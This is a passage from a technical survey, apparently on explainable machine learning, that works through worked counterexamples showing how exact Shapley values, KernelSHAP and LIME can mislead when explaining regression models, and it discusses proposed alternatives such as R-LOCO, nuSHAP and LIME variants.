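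The explanation's starting point also depends on the output scale. If the background data contain one flat at 100,000 euros and one at 400,000, the average price is 250,000, but the average log price corresponds to 200,000. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an equivalent example for credit scores, in which log-odds of 0 and 4 average to 2, but averaging the two probabilities and converting the result back gives log-odds of 1.05.

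Letzgus and colleagues recommend having the model predict in the original unit or, if the target was transformed for training, converting the output back before explaining it. With KernelSHAP or LIME, this means passing in a function that returns predictions in euros. The drawback is that a model that was purely additive in logarithms now has interactions, which the explanation has to divide among the features.

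## Regression models for which exact Shapley values mislead

KernelSHAP has no sampling error when it evaluates every coalition, and if the features are also independent, marginal and conditional Shapley values coincide. Several researchers have proved that, even in this ideal case, exact Shapley values for models with real-valued outputs can be zero for a feature that determines the prediction and well above zero for a feature that has no effect on it.

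### Two features and four outputs

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the smallest example, a model with two on/off features. The model outputs $1-6a$ for the input (0, 0), $1+2a$ for (0, 1), and 1 for both (1, 0) and (1, 1), where $a$ is any nonzero number. All four inputs are equally likely, and the instance to explain is (1, 1). When feature 1 is on, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2.

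Suppose electricity customers on a fixed tariff pay 100 euros every month, while those on a variable tariff pay 40 euros in a mild month and 120 in a cold one. This is the same model with $a = 0.1$ and the output in hundreds of euros. The customer in question has a fixed tariff, and the month was cold.

| Known features | Average output | Average bill in euros |
|---|---|---|
| none | $1-a$ | 90 |
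| feature 1 (fixed tariff) | $1$ | 100 |
| feature 2 (cold month) | $1+a$ | 110 |
| both | $1$ | 100 |

With two features there are only two orders to average over.

| Feature | Change when added first | Change when added second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed tariff) | $1-(1-a) = a$ | $1-(1+a) = -a$ | $0$ |
| 2 (cold month) | $(1+a)-(1-a) = 2a$ | $1-1 = 0$ | $a$ |

The exact Shapley values are 0 euros for the tariff and 10 euros for the cold month. They sum to the 10 euros by which the bill exceeds the average, but this customer would have paid the same 100 euros in a mild month.

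The tariff's Shapley value is zero because two effects cancel. Learning that the tariff is fixed raises the expected bill from 90 to 100 euros if the weather is unknown, but lowers it from 110 to 100 euros if the month is known to be cold.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, point out that game theorists generally assume a larger coalition is worth at least as much as a smaller one. A model's average output can instead fall when a feature is added. In the billing example, the cold month alone is worth 110 euros, but the cold month plus the fixed tariff is worth only 100, so contributions can be negative and can cancel. Amoukou and Brunel contrast this with a value function used for whole models, the share of the output's variance that a coalition explains. That share never falls when a feature is added, so nothing cancels. For the bills, it gives a third of the variance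 to the tariff and two thirds to the weather. But these shares describe all customers, so they don't explain the single bill that the customer on the fixed tariff asked about.

### What a zero attribution means

Whether the attributions of 0 and 10 euros are wrong depends on what they are supposed to measure. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. For the bill, the only such set contains only the tariff, so the tariff is relevant and the weather isn't. A later overview, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), defines scores as misleading if a relevant feature gets zero or an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score.

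One reply is that Shapley values measure contributions relative to an average, not whether a feature suffices to fix the output. The converse of the null-player property is false, so a feature can get an attribution of zero even if it changes the value of some coalitions. Even a linear model of flat prices violates the relevance criterion, because size gets zero for a flat of exactly average size, although adding ten square metres would change the predicted price. That zero is reasonable, because the flat's size doesn't explain why its predicted price differs from the average.

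The 10 euros attributed to the cold month are harder to defend. They come entirely from the ordering that adds the weather first, when the average still includes customers on variable tariffs. A cold month raises the average bill over all customers from 90 to 110 euros, but it did not raise this customer's bill. The customer who reads "cold month: +10 euros" will probably think it did.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which the output was a real number, the hazard ratio for patient survival. The study took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on that ratio. The reply that Shapley values are averages correctly defends their definition, but it doesn't justify this inference.

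Huang and Marques-Silva have been publishing counterexamples since 2023, first for classifiers. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they anticipated the objection that other definitions of the Shapley value exist, and answered that they use the standard one. They also anticipated the objection that their examples are artificial, and answered that the counterexamples are very numerous.

 

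For yes-or-no classifiers, Létoffé and colleagues support the second answer with proofs that cover models of almost any size. One four-feature model outputs 1 when feature 4 is on and exactly one of the other three is off, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are on, the output is 0, and features 1 to 3 are enough to guarantee this whether feature 4 is on or off. Yet feature 4 gets the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.17, against −0.12 for each of the others. Such proofs show that there is no limit to the number of bad cases, but these could still be rare among trained models.

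Other answers to the critics are more general. One defence, quoted in the 2026 overview, acknowledges SHAP's limitations but appeals to its demonstrated effectiveness, its role in discoveries published in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues respond that popularity can't establish rigour, which is fair, although a record of useful results would be some evidence in SHAP's favour if anyone had measured it. A newsletter post, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, argues that one harmful scenario doesn't make a method useless, just as one electric shock doesn't make toasters useless. It adds that nobody has a representative sample of real applications with which to judge whether explanation methods do more good than harm.

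### Outputs that vary continuously

A model with three distinct outputs is hardly a typical regression model, so Létoffé and colleagues built one whose outputs vary continuously over whole ranges. Both features are uniform between −0.5 and 1.5, and

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } x_1 \ge 0.5 \\ x_2 - 2 & \text{if } x_1 < 0.5 \text{ and } x_2 < 0.5 \\ x_2 + 1 & \text{if } x_1 < 0.5 \text{ and } x_2 \ge 0.5 . \end{cases}$$

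The instance is again (1, 1), with output 1. Real-valued outputs are rarely exactly equal, so determining which features are relevant now requires a tolerance $\delta$. Two outputs count as the same if they differ by at most $\delta$, and Létoffé and colleagues choose a $\delta$ below 1/4. If $x_1$ is 1, the output is exactly 1. If $x_1$ is below 0.5, the output differs from 1 by at least 0.5, whatever the value of $x_2$. Feature 2 therefore never affects whether the output stays within the tolerance.

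The average output is 1/2 with neither feature known, 1 with only feature 1 known, 3/2 with only feature 2 known, and 1 with both known. These are the averages in the first table with $a = 1/2$, so the Shapley values are 0 for feature 1 and 1/2 for feature 2.

This function jumps at $x_1 = 0.5$, which invites the objection that many regression models are continuous. The next version is not only continuous but Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that there is a limit on how steep it can get. Researchers use such limits to make models robust against small malicious changes to the input. Both features are now uniform between 0 and 2. For positive $a$, the formula can be rearranged as $x_1$ plus a correction:

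$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x_1 \le 1,\ x_2 \le 1 \\ 4a\,(x_1-1) & \text{if } x_1 \ge 1,\ x_2 \le 1 \\ 4a\,(x_1-1)(2-x_2) & \text{if } x_1 \ge 1,\ x_2 \ge 1 \\ 28a\,(x_1-1)(x_2-1) & \text{if } x_1 \le 1,\ x_2 \ge 1 . \end{cases}$$

Every correction is zero at $x_1 = 1$, so setting feature 1 to 1 again fixes the output at 1. The averages are $1-a$, 1, $1+a$ and 1, as in the first table, so the Shapley values are again 0 and $a$.

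Outputs far from the instance mostly determine the Shapley values here. With $a = 1/4$, the output at the corner (0, 2) is −7, and the last correction lowers the average output from 1.19 to 0.75. At the instance, a small change in $x_2$ has no effect on the output.

Feature 1's zero is less striking in this version because $x_1 = 1$ is also its average value, so the plain linear model $f = x_1$ would give it zero too. Feature 2's attribution of $a$ does need explaining, and the steepness limit restricts its size. In this family of models, an attribution of $a$ requires a slope of up to $28a$ somewhere in feature 2, so a gentler function produces a smaller error, but the ranking stays wrong however small $a$ is.

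Létoffé and colleagues also argue that smooth models can have misleading Shapley values. Their continuous function has creases, for example along $x_1 = 1$. In a very narrow strip around each crease, they replace the function with polynomials that match it and its first $n$ derivatives at the strip's edges. Infinitely many polynomials meet these conditions, so they can pick one that leaves the average output unchanged. The resulting model has the same Shapley values and can be made differentiable any number of times. They describe this construction but don't write out the function.

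### A feature that matters only elsewhere

Amoukou and Brunel's example looks more like something a learning algorithm might produce. The model has six independent features and switches between two formulas:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 . \end{cases}$$

Suppose every feature averages zero and $x_6$ is positive half the time. The instance has $x_6 = -1$, $x_1 = 1$, $x_3 = 2$ and zeros elsewhere, so its output is 1. Feature 3 isn't in the formula that produced this output, and changing it alone would leave the output at 1.

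Feature 3's Shapley value is nevertheless 0.5. In half of all orders, feature 3 comes after feature 6. The model is then already known to use the first formula, so adding feature 3 changes nothing. In the other half, feature 6 is still unknown, so there is a 50% chance that the second formula applies. Learning that $x_3$ is 2 instead of its average of 0 then raises the expected output by $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Averaging 0 and 1 gives 0.5.

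The same reasoning gives feature 1 an attribution of 0.75 and feature 6 one of −0.25, so the total is 1, as it should be. Feature 6's negative attribution makes sense only together with feature 3's positive one. Learning that $x_6$ is −1 rules out the second formula and removes the credit that feature 3 had received, which a user who looks at feature 3 alone doesn't see.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for models that divide the input space into boxes and use a separate linear formula in each. An instance's Shapley values depend on the formulas in other boxes as well as its own, with weights that reflect how likely the instance is to fall in each box when only some of its features are known. Regression trees are one example, with a constant in each box. Amoukou and Brunel argue that the problem extends to neural networks built from piecewise-linear units, because these also use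 different linear formulas in different regions.

The theorem concerns features that matter for some inputs but not for the instance being explained. It is sometimes described too broadly, as showing that Shapley values assign importance to features with no influence on the model. By the null-player property, a feature that no formula uses and that plays no part in choosing between formulas still gets exactly zero. A similar problem has been reported with LIME.

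### Explaining by region

As an alternative, Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO (regional leave out covariates), which measures importance within groups of similar cases:

1. Fit one predictor with all the features, and one more for each feature with that feature left out.
2. For every row of data, record how much the squared error grows when each feature is missing.
3. Group the rows that show similar patterns of error growth.
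4. Give each instance the average error growth of its group. A new instance joins the group whose rows are closest to it.

In the six-feature example, with every feature uniform between −1 and 1, rows with negative $x_6$ have an average error growth of 1/3 for features 1, 2 and 6 and zero for the rest, so feature 3 no longer gets any credit. The researchers prove that if a group lies entirely within one box, its attributions don't depend on the formulas in other boxes. If the group is mixed, the error grows with the share of rows from outside the box.

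In a test on this model, the researchers left out feature 6 and counted how many of the two features in the active formula each method ranked in its top two. R-LOCO got 97% right, LIME 53% and Shapley values 41%. The Shapley result is surprisingly low. By the calculation above, a feature in the active formula keeps three quarters of its effect and one in the inactive formula keeps a quarter, so exact Shapley values should get about 80% right with these uniform features. The way the researchers estimated or scored the Shapley values may explain part of the gap.

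On a harder model with interactions, R-LOCO's score fell to 67%, against 44% for both of the others. It rose to 94% when the researchers supplied the correct groups, so the grouping is the main weakness. The grouping fails in their simple example, where $f = x_2$ if $x_1$ is at least zero and $f = -x_2$ otherwise. Leaving out either feature adds $x_2^2$ to the squared error under both formulas, so separating the groups requires recording the direction of the error as well.

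Unlike KernelSHAP, R-LOCO also scores features by lost accuracy, so its scores don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and they don't sum to the difference between a price and the average price. R-LOCO is a reasonable tool for finding which features matter in a region, but it can't replace an itemised explanation in euros.

### What an attribution reveals about nearby inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the model, Shapley values alone can't guarantee even a careful user a better answer than a random guess to questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output.

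Their theorem covers any method that is both complete (their word for efficient) and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. Linear here means that whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone.

A model with one feature illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose it predicts the price of an 80-square-metre flat from its size. By completeness, the attribution for size must be the flat's predicted price minus the average predicted price. Changing how the model values flats above 200 square metres changes that average, and so can give the attribution any value, positive or negative. The predictions for flats between 70 and 90 square metres stay the same, so we can't tell from the attribution whether the price rises or falls with size there. The same construction works with more features, because a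 model may ignore all but one of them, and linearity then reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

The conditions are mild. The feature must be continuous, and some of the background data must lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. The set of possible models must also include models that combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this last condition.

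Bilodeau and colleagues consider rules that use the attribution to decide which of two local behaviours, such as "rising" or "falling", a model shows. They measure a rule by its worst-case success rate on models of each kind. Under these conditions, the two rates can't add up to more than 1, the total a coin toss achieves, for any rule or pair of behaviours. Shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't help, because the attribution still depends on the distant background data.

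This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages over a simple family of models, $f(x) = cx^n - x$, with $c$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and the instance at $x = 1$. For suitable background data, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25 to 50% of models. For example, if $n = 2$ and the background is uniform between −1.5 and 1.5, the slope at the instance is $2c - 1$, which is positive when $c$ exceeds 0.5. The attribution is $0.25c - 1$, which is positive when $c$ exceeds 4. The signs therefore disagree when $c$ is between 0.5 and 4, which is the case for 31% of models.

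They then trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Only one of the eight tasks, predicting the age of abalone (a sea snail), was a regression. For each network, they checked whether attributions from KernelSHAP, or from a related SHAP method for images, could predict the direction of a feature's effect nearby and whether the feature had much effect at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The theorem's negative conclusion therefore carried over to trained networks, though the experiments provide little evidence specific to regression.

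If the model is known to be linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour. For small enough changes to the input, the slope at the instance predicts the change in output. Anyone who can run KernelSHAP can also run the model directly on the inputs they care about. Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough random queries will detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided that the model's steepness has a known limit. In one of their examples, with ten features and a steepness of at most 1, about 20,000 queries detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never wrongly report sensitivity. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. One query is enough to answer a single question, such as what the flat would cost with ten more square metres.

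### Replacing the value function

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva argued that Shapley values mislead because they count coalitions that should be left out. In later work, they attributed the problem instead to the value function, which Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not specify.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, keep the Shapley formula but replace the average output with a yes-or-no test:

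$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ keeps the output within the tolerance} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates the resulting Shapley values by adding features in random orders and counting how often each feature turns a 0 into a 1. An irrelevant feature never does, so its estimate is exactly zero even with a small sample.

In the electricity bill example, the new scores are 1 for the tariff and 0 for the weather, as the critics wanted, but these scores depend on the tolerance.

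| Tolerance in euros | What is enough to keep the bill near 100 | Tariff's score | Weather's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 20 | the tariff | 1 | 0 |
| from 20 to just under 60 | either feature alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 or more | nothing needs fixing | 0 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 20 euros, knowing that the month was cold is sufficient, because the bill is then either 100 or 120. Létoffé and colleagues suggest a tolerance of at most $a$, here 10 euros, for this model. That works when the model's outputs are known in advance. For house prices, someone has to decide whether a difference of 1,000 or 10,000 euros matters, and the scores can change abruptly at the threshold. A classifier doesn't need this choice, because two predictions are either the same class or different classes.

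Checking every possible input is too slow for complex models, so nuSHAP checks a sample. It looks for rows that share the instance's values on the fixed features but have a different output, and if there are none, the features pass the test. Continuous features can therefore pass simply because no other row has the same value. For example, if the sample is an ordinary table of flats and no other flat has exactly 83.4 square metres, size alone passes. The user can prevent this by treating nearby values as equal, which requires a second tolerance.

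Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the SHAP library on 11 classification datasets. The SHAP scores came from the library's model-agnostic routines other than KernelSHAP. The researchers compared the top five features using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common. The average overlap was 0.84 on the iris flower data, 0.37 on census incomes, 0.05 on an insurance dataset and zero on images of handwritten digits.

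Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's and nuSHAP's rankings have essentially no correlation and that SHAP's are misleading in almost all of the tests. The iris result doesn't fit the first claim. The second follows only if nuSHAP's ranking is the correct one, and they call it non-misleading because it satisfies their own relevance criterion. The comparison does show that, on real data, asking how much a feature moved the output from its average often gives a different answer from asking whether the feature helps guarantee the output.

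For regression, the new scores also lose information about amounts. They depend on which outputs count as similar, not on the output values themselves, so a feature that guarantees a price of 300,000 euros scores the same as one that guarantees 3 million. The scores are never negative and have no unit. They could show the electricity customer that the tariff alone determined the bill, but not why it was 10 euros above the average.

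## What LIME's linear fit computes on a real-valued function

LIME fits a linear formula to a model's outputs, but even when the model is itself linear, the size of each coefficient depends on where the bins lie. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this in two 2020 papers on real-valued outputs. *Explaining the Explainer* calculates the coefficients that a simplified LIME returns for a linear model, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* extends the calculation to the library's default settings and to nonlinear models. Both papers also show that LIME gives no weight to features the model does not use. In the simplified version, the size of a coefficient also depends on the bandwidth.

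### The steps of tabular LIME

For tables of numbers, the standard LIME library works as follows.

1. Make bins. LIME cuts each feature's range at the quartiles of the training data, so that each of the four bins holds a quarter of the rows. It records the mean and standard deviation of the rows in each bin.
2. Draw samples. For each feature, LIME picks one of the four bins with equal probability. It then draws a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, truncated so that the value stays inside the bin. It creates 5,000 samples this way.
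3. Run the model on every sample.
4. Convert the samples to indicators. Each feature becomes 1 if its value is in the same bin as the instance's value, and 0 otherwise.
5. Weight the samples. If $k$ features of a sample are in a different bin from the instance, the sample's weight is $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the bandwidth.
6. Fit a linear formula to the model's outputs by ridge regression, with the indicators as inputs. The coefficients are the attributions.

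LIME draws each feature separately, so a sample can be a very small flat with six rooms even if the training data contain no such flat.

LIME's documentation gives the default bandwidth as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which is 2.37 for ten features. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as $0.75d$ in one paper and $\sqrt{0.75d}$ in the other, which would be 7.5 and 2.74. With the documented default, a sample that shares every bin with the instance has a weight of 1, and a sample that shares none has a weight of 0.41, however many features there are. The default weights therefore favour nearby samples only slightly.

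The documentation specifies ridge regression but not the penalty strength. Garreau and von Luxburg, who worked from the library's code as of April 2022, give it as 1, which is too weak to matter with 5,000 samples and an ordinary bandwidth. In their test on a linear model, the coefficients with a penalty of 1 looked the same as with no penalty, and shrank visibly when they raised it to 1,000. They also switched off the library's feature selection, which by default limits an explanation to ten features.

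### A difference between two averages

With enough samples and no penalty, the coefficients settle at fixed values, for which Garreau and von Luxburg give a general formula. It can be rearranged into something simple:

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_w[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in the instance's bin}] - \mathbb{E}_w[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in another bin}] ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average output over the samples, counted with their weights. This works because LIME picks the bins independently and the weight is a product of one factor per feature, so the indicators are uncorrelated. Least squares then fits each indicator as if it were the only one, and the best coefficient for a single yes-or-no variable is the difference between the averages of the two groups.

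LIME's charts label each bar with a range, such as "60 < size ≤ 80". The coefficient measures how much higher the output is, on average, when the size is in that range than when it isn't.

For a linear model, the other features cancel out of this difference. If $\lambda_j$ is the slope in feature $j$, $p$ is the number of bins, $m_b$ is the average of the values drawn in bin $b$ and $b^*$ is the instance's bin, then

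$$\beta_j = \lambda_j\Big(m_{b^*} - \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b\neq b^*} m_b\Big) .$$

So each coefficient is proportional to the true slope, and a feature with a slope of zero gets a coefficient of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that an unused feature also gets a coefficient of zero in any nonlinear model with bounded outputs. Their simulations with 10 and 20 features matched the formula closely. When they trained a nonlinear model on wine data without the last six features, LIME's coefficients for those six were zero apart from sampling noise.

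The multiplier in brackets causes the trouble because it varies between features and between bins. Suppose a model predicts a price of 5,000 euros per square metre for flats whose sizes are spread evenly between 20 and 100 square metres. The four bins then have average sizes of 30, 50, 70 and 90 square metres. The multiplier for a flat in the third bin is 70 minus the average of 30, 50 and 90, or about 13.3 square metres. For a flat in the top bin, it is 90 minus the average of 30, 50 and 70, or 40 square metres.

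| Size of the flat | Bin | LIME's coefficient for size | Exact Shapley value | Surrogate's price minus model's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m² | 60–80 | 66,667 | 25,000 | +25,000 |
| 79 m² | 60–80 | 66,667 | 95,000 | −45,000 |
| 81 m² | 80–100 | 200,000 | 105,000 | +45,000 |
| 99 m² | 80–100 | 200,000 | 195,000 | −45,000 |

With its default settings, LIME returns amounts in euros, not slopes. Its coefficient equals the slope times the distance between the bin's average size and the overall average of 60, multiplied by 4/3 because LIME compares the bin with the other three bins rather than with the whole market. The coefficient is a coarse version of the Shapley value, which uses the flat's own distance from 60.

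Two instances in the same bins get the same explanation, up to sampling noise, but explanations jump when a small change moves an instance across a bin edge. The model's prices for the 79 and 81 square metre flats differ by 10,000 euros, while LIME's coefficients differ by 133,333.

Changing the number of bins can reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. With five equal bins, the 65 square metre flat falls in the middle one, from 52 to 68. The average area in that bin is 60, the same as across the other four, so the coefficient is zero however steep the price curve is. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a linear model with ten features. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins, but nearly all of them vanished with five, for the same model and instance.

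The library offers quartiles, deciles and an entropy-based split, so five equal bins would require custom code. But quartiles can have the same effect when a feature is skewed. If the four bins of an income variable average 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 60,000 euros, the third bin's average equals the average of the other three, and LIME gives income a weight of zero for everyone in that bin. As with Shapley values, this zero misleads a user who takes it to mean that the model ignores income.

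### When the bandwidth removes a feature

For a linear model, the bandwidth has no effect on the default coefficients, because every sample outside the instance's bin gets the same penalty for that feature, however far it is from the instance. The simplified LIME in Garreau and von Luxburg's first analysis instead weights a sample $s$ by its actual distance from the instance $x$, using $\exp(-\lVert s-x\rVert^2/2\nu^2)$. It draws samples from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ in feature $j$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature, and uses that distribution's quartiles as the bins.

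Multiplying a normal density by these weights gives another normal density. The weighted samples therefore behave like draws from a normal distribution whose mean and variance are

$$\tilde\mu_j = \frac{\nu^2\mu_j + \sigma^2 x_j}{\nu^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = \frac{\nu^2\sigma^2}{\nu^2+\sigma^2} .$$

The mean lies between the data's average and the instance, and a smaller bandwidth moves it towards the instance. For a linear model with slope $a_j$, the coefficients converge to

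$$\beta_j = \frac{-a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)} .$$

Let $q_-$ and $q_+$ be the edges of the instance's bin. Then $\alpha_j$ is the share of the total weight that falls inside the bin, and

$$\theta_j = \tilde\sigma\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{q_+-\tilde\mu_j}{\tilde\sigma}\right) - \varphi\!\left(\frac{q_--\tilde\mu_j}{\tilde\sigma}\right)\right] ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution. So $\theta_j$ compares the height of the curve at the bin's two edges. The average of feature $j$ inside the bin is $\tilde\mu_j - \theta_j/\alpha_j$ and the average outside is $\tilde\mu_j + \theta_j/(1-\alpha_j)$. Subtracting them and multiplying by the slope gives the formula for $\beta_j$, which is again a difference between two averages.

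Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further features that the model ignores. At a bandwidth of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for $x_1$, −4.1 for $x_2$, and zero for the other eight. The first feature therefore looks almost three times as important as the second, although the function is equally steep in both. They conclude that users shouldn't rely much on the size of the coefficients. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the second feature's coefficient fell to zero, while the first's did not.

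The bandwidth at which this happens follows from the formula. The coefficient is zero when $\theta_j$ is zero, which requires the curve to be equally high at both edges of the bin. Since the curve is symmetric, its centre $\tilde\mu_j$ must then be at the bin's midpoint $m_j = (q_-+q_+)/2$. Setting $\tilde\mu_j = m_j$ and solving for the bandwidth gives

$$\nu_{\text{crit}}^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{x_j - m_j}{m_j - \mu_j} .$$

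A solution exists only if this quantity is positive, meaning the midpoint lies between the data's average and the instance. The two outer bins have no midpoint because they extend to infinity, so features in those bins can't vanish this way.

The coefficient also changes sign at this point. For a feature with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a slope of 10, an instance at 0.5 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.674, which has a midpoint of 0.337, and the critical bandwidth is 0.69. The formula gives a coefficient of about +1.3 at a bandwidth of 1 and about −1.1 at a bandwidth of 0.5. The model's output rises with the feature everywhere, but with a narrow bandwidth, most of the weight outside the bin lies just above its upper edge, the edge nearer the instance, so the outputs outside the bin are higher on average than those inside. The negative coefficient correctly reflects that difference, but few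 users would guess that this is what LIME is comparing.

### Why the surrogate misses the prediction

At the instance, all indicators are 1, so the surrogate's prediction is the intercept plus all the coefficients. For a linear model, this sum equals the model's output at the average values of the instance's bins. In the flats example, the surrogate therefore predicts the price of a 90 square metre flat for every flat in the top bin. The last column of the table shows the resulting errors, which reach 45,000 euros.

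More samples don't remove the error, because it comes from the bins. Garreau and von Luxburg repeated their two-feature experiment 100 times, and the errors clustered around the nonzero value that their formula predicts. The error disappears only by coincidence, for example if the instance sits exactly at its bins' averages or if errors in different features cancel. More samples don't remove the default version's error on a nonlinear model either, because the surrogate is constant within a bin while the model's output usually varies.

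KernelSHAP's constraint on the sum of its attributions rules out this discrepancy. With LIME, the bars and the intercept add up to a different price from the one the model predicted for the flat. That may not matter to someone who only wants a classifier's top features, but it leaves an owner who wants an itemised valuation with 45,000 euros unexplained.

Users can notice the gap from two values the library returns, the surrogate's prediction at the instance and its $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces). The prediction is easy to interpret, but a low $R^2$ is more ambiguous, because binning lowers it even when the model is linear. If all samples count equally, the surrogate for a flat in the top bin reproduces about 57% of the variation in price. For a flat in the bin below, it reproduces about 6%, which most people would take as a sign of a strongly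 curved model.

### Trees and other nonlinear models

Without feature selection, LIME's coefficients for a sum of models are the sums of its coefficients for each model, as with Shapley values. A random forest can therefore be analyzed tree by tree, and each tree leaf by leaf, where a leaf is a box in which the tree predicts a constant. Garreau and von Luxburg give the exact coefficients for a single box. These depend on how many of the instance's features fall outside the bins that contain the box, but not on how far outside they fall.

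Suppose a model adds a premium of 100,000 euros for flats in the top quarter of both size and floor, and nothing for any others. A large flat on the ground floor gets no premium, and would get none at any size. With the default bandwidth for two features, LIME still attributes +21,900 euros to its size and −11,400 to its floor, because samples with a large size sometimes have a high floor too, and then the premium applies. For a flat that receives the premium, LIME attributes 34,200 euros to each feature.

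KernelSHAP does the same here, as Shapley values did in Amoukou and Brunel's six-feature example. With background flats spread evenly over all combinations of bins, it attributes +9,375 euros to size and −15,625 to floor. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in a regression tree they trained on a function with a single bump. LIME gave the first feature a high coefficient at two points far from the bump, because both points were in line with the bump. Garreau and von Luxburg expect such alignments to be rarer with many features, and suggest that weights based on actual distances might reduce the effect.

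With nonlinear models, the bandwidth matters in the default version too. On a kernel regressor, a smooth nonlinear model, trained on wine data, the coefficient of one feature changed sign as the bandwidth varied. All the coefficients went to zero at very small bandwidths and stabilized at very large ones. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend a large bandwidth and consider the default a good choice. A large bandwidth keeps the coefficients stable but makes the explanation less local. When the bandwidth is very large, every sample counts equally, and the coefficient compares averages over the whole dataset.

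### How local the neighbourhood is

If the user turns off binning, the library by default draws its samples from a normal distribution centred on the average of the data, and only the weights pull the fit towards the instance. The formula for $\tilde\mu_j$ shows that this pull is weak. With ten features measured in standard deviations, the default bandwidth puts the centre of the weighted samples 15% of the way from the average to the instance, and their spread is 92% of the original. The explanation for a flat two standard deviations larger than average is therefore centred on flats 0.3 standard deviations larger than average. This does no harm if the model is linear, because the slope is the same everywhere, but if the price curve is steeper for large flats, the explanation understates the slope for this flat. A separate setting centres the samples on the instance, but the neighbourhood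 stays wide unless the user also reduces the bandwidth.

The right neighbourhood depends on the question. Han and colleagues describe LIME, KernelSHAP and six other methods as ways of approximating a function, which differ in the neighbourhood they sample and the error they minimise. They propose that, at minimum, a method should return the model when the model is linear. Methods that add small continuous noise to the input meet this requirement. When LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on or off, they instead return each slope multiplied by the feature's value.

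Switching features on and off can also miss a pattern completely. Han and colleagues use sine waves to show this. Suppose energy demand varies over the day as $10\sin(2\pi t/24)$, where $t$ is the hour. Demand is zero at both noon and midnight. An explanation for noon that replaces $t$ with 0 compares two equal outputs and gives the hour an attribution of zero, although demand at noon is falling by 2.6 units per hour.

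The proof of the no-free-lunch theorem finds an input where an explanation fits badly and builds a second neighbourhood around it. The theorem doesn't establish how far away that input is, so it isn't an argument against choosing a particular neighbourhood and sampling from it.

In one regression experiment, they trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 health and economic features in World Health Organization data. They then explained 100 predictions with seven methods, including a version of LIME that used on/off switches without quartile bins. To test each explanation, they altered the features it ranked as least important and measured how far the prediction moved, with smaller changes counting as better. LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best methods when features were replaced with zero, but methods based on slopes did better when noise was added instead. The result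 depended on whether the test altered inputs in the same way as the method did. This is a reason to be careful with any benchmark that reports a single faithfulness score.

### Repairs

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) sorts dozens of published LIME variants by which step of LIME they change and which problem they target. The table lists those that change the neighbourhood or the shape of the surrogate. Fidelity is how well the surrogate matches the model, and stability is how little the explanation changes between similar inputs or repeated runs.

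| Change | Variants | Problem targeted | Needs a decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the bandwidth automatically | OptiLIME, Kernel-LIME | Stability and fidelity; locality | No |
| Draw the samples close to the instance | GLIME | Stability and fidelity | No |
| Draw samples that resemble the training data | ALIME, GMM-LIME, MeLIME | Stability and fidelity | No |
| Use the instance's nearest neighbours in the training data | DLIME | Stability | No |
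| Fit a quadratic formula or a tree | QLIME, LIMEtree | Locality; fidelity | No |
| Draw samples near the boundary between classes | LSLIME, US-LIME | Locality; fidelity | Yes |

The table lists what the variants are meant to improve, not measured gains. Knab and colleagues found public code for only about half of the variants, and many papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME. They say this makes it hard to tell whether a variant is better than the others.

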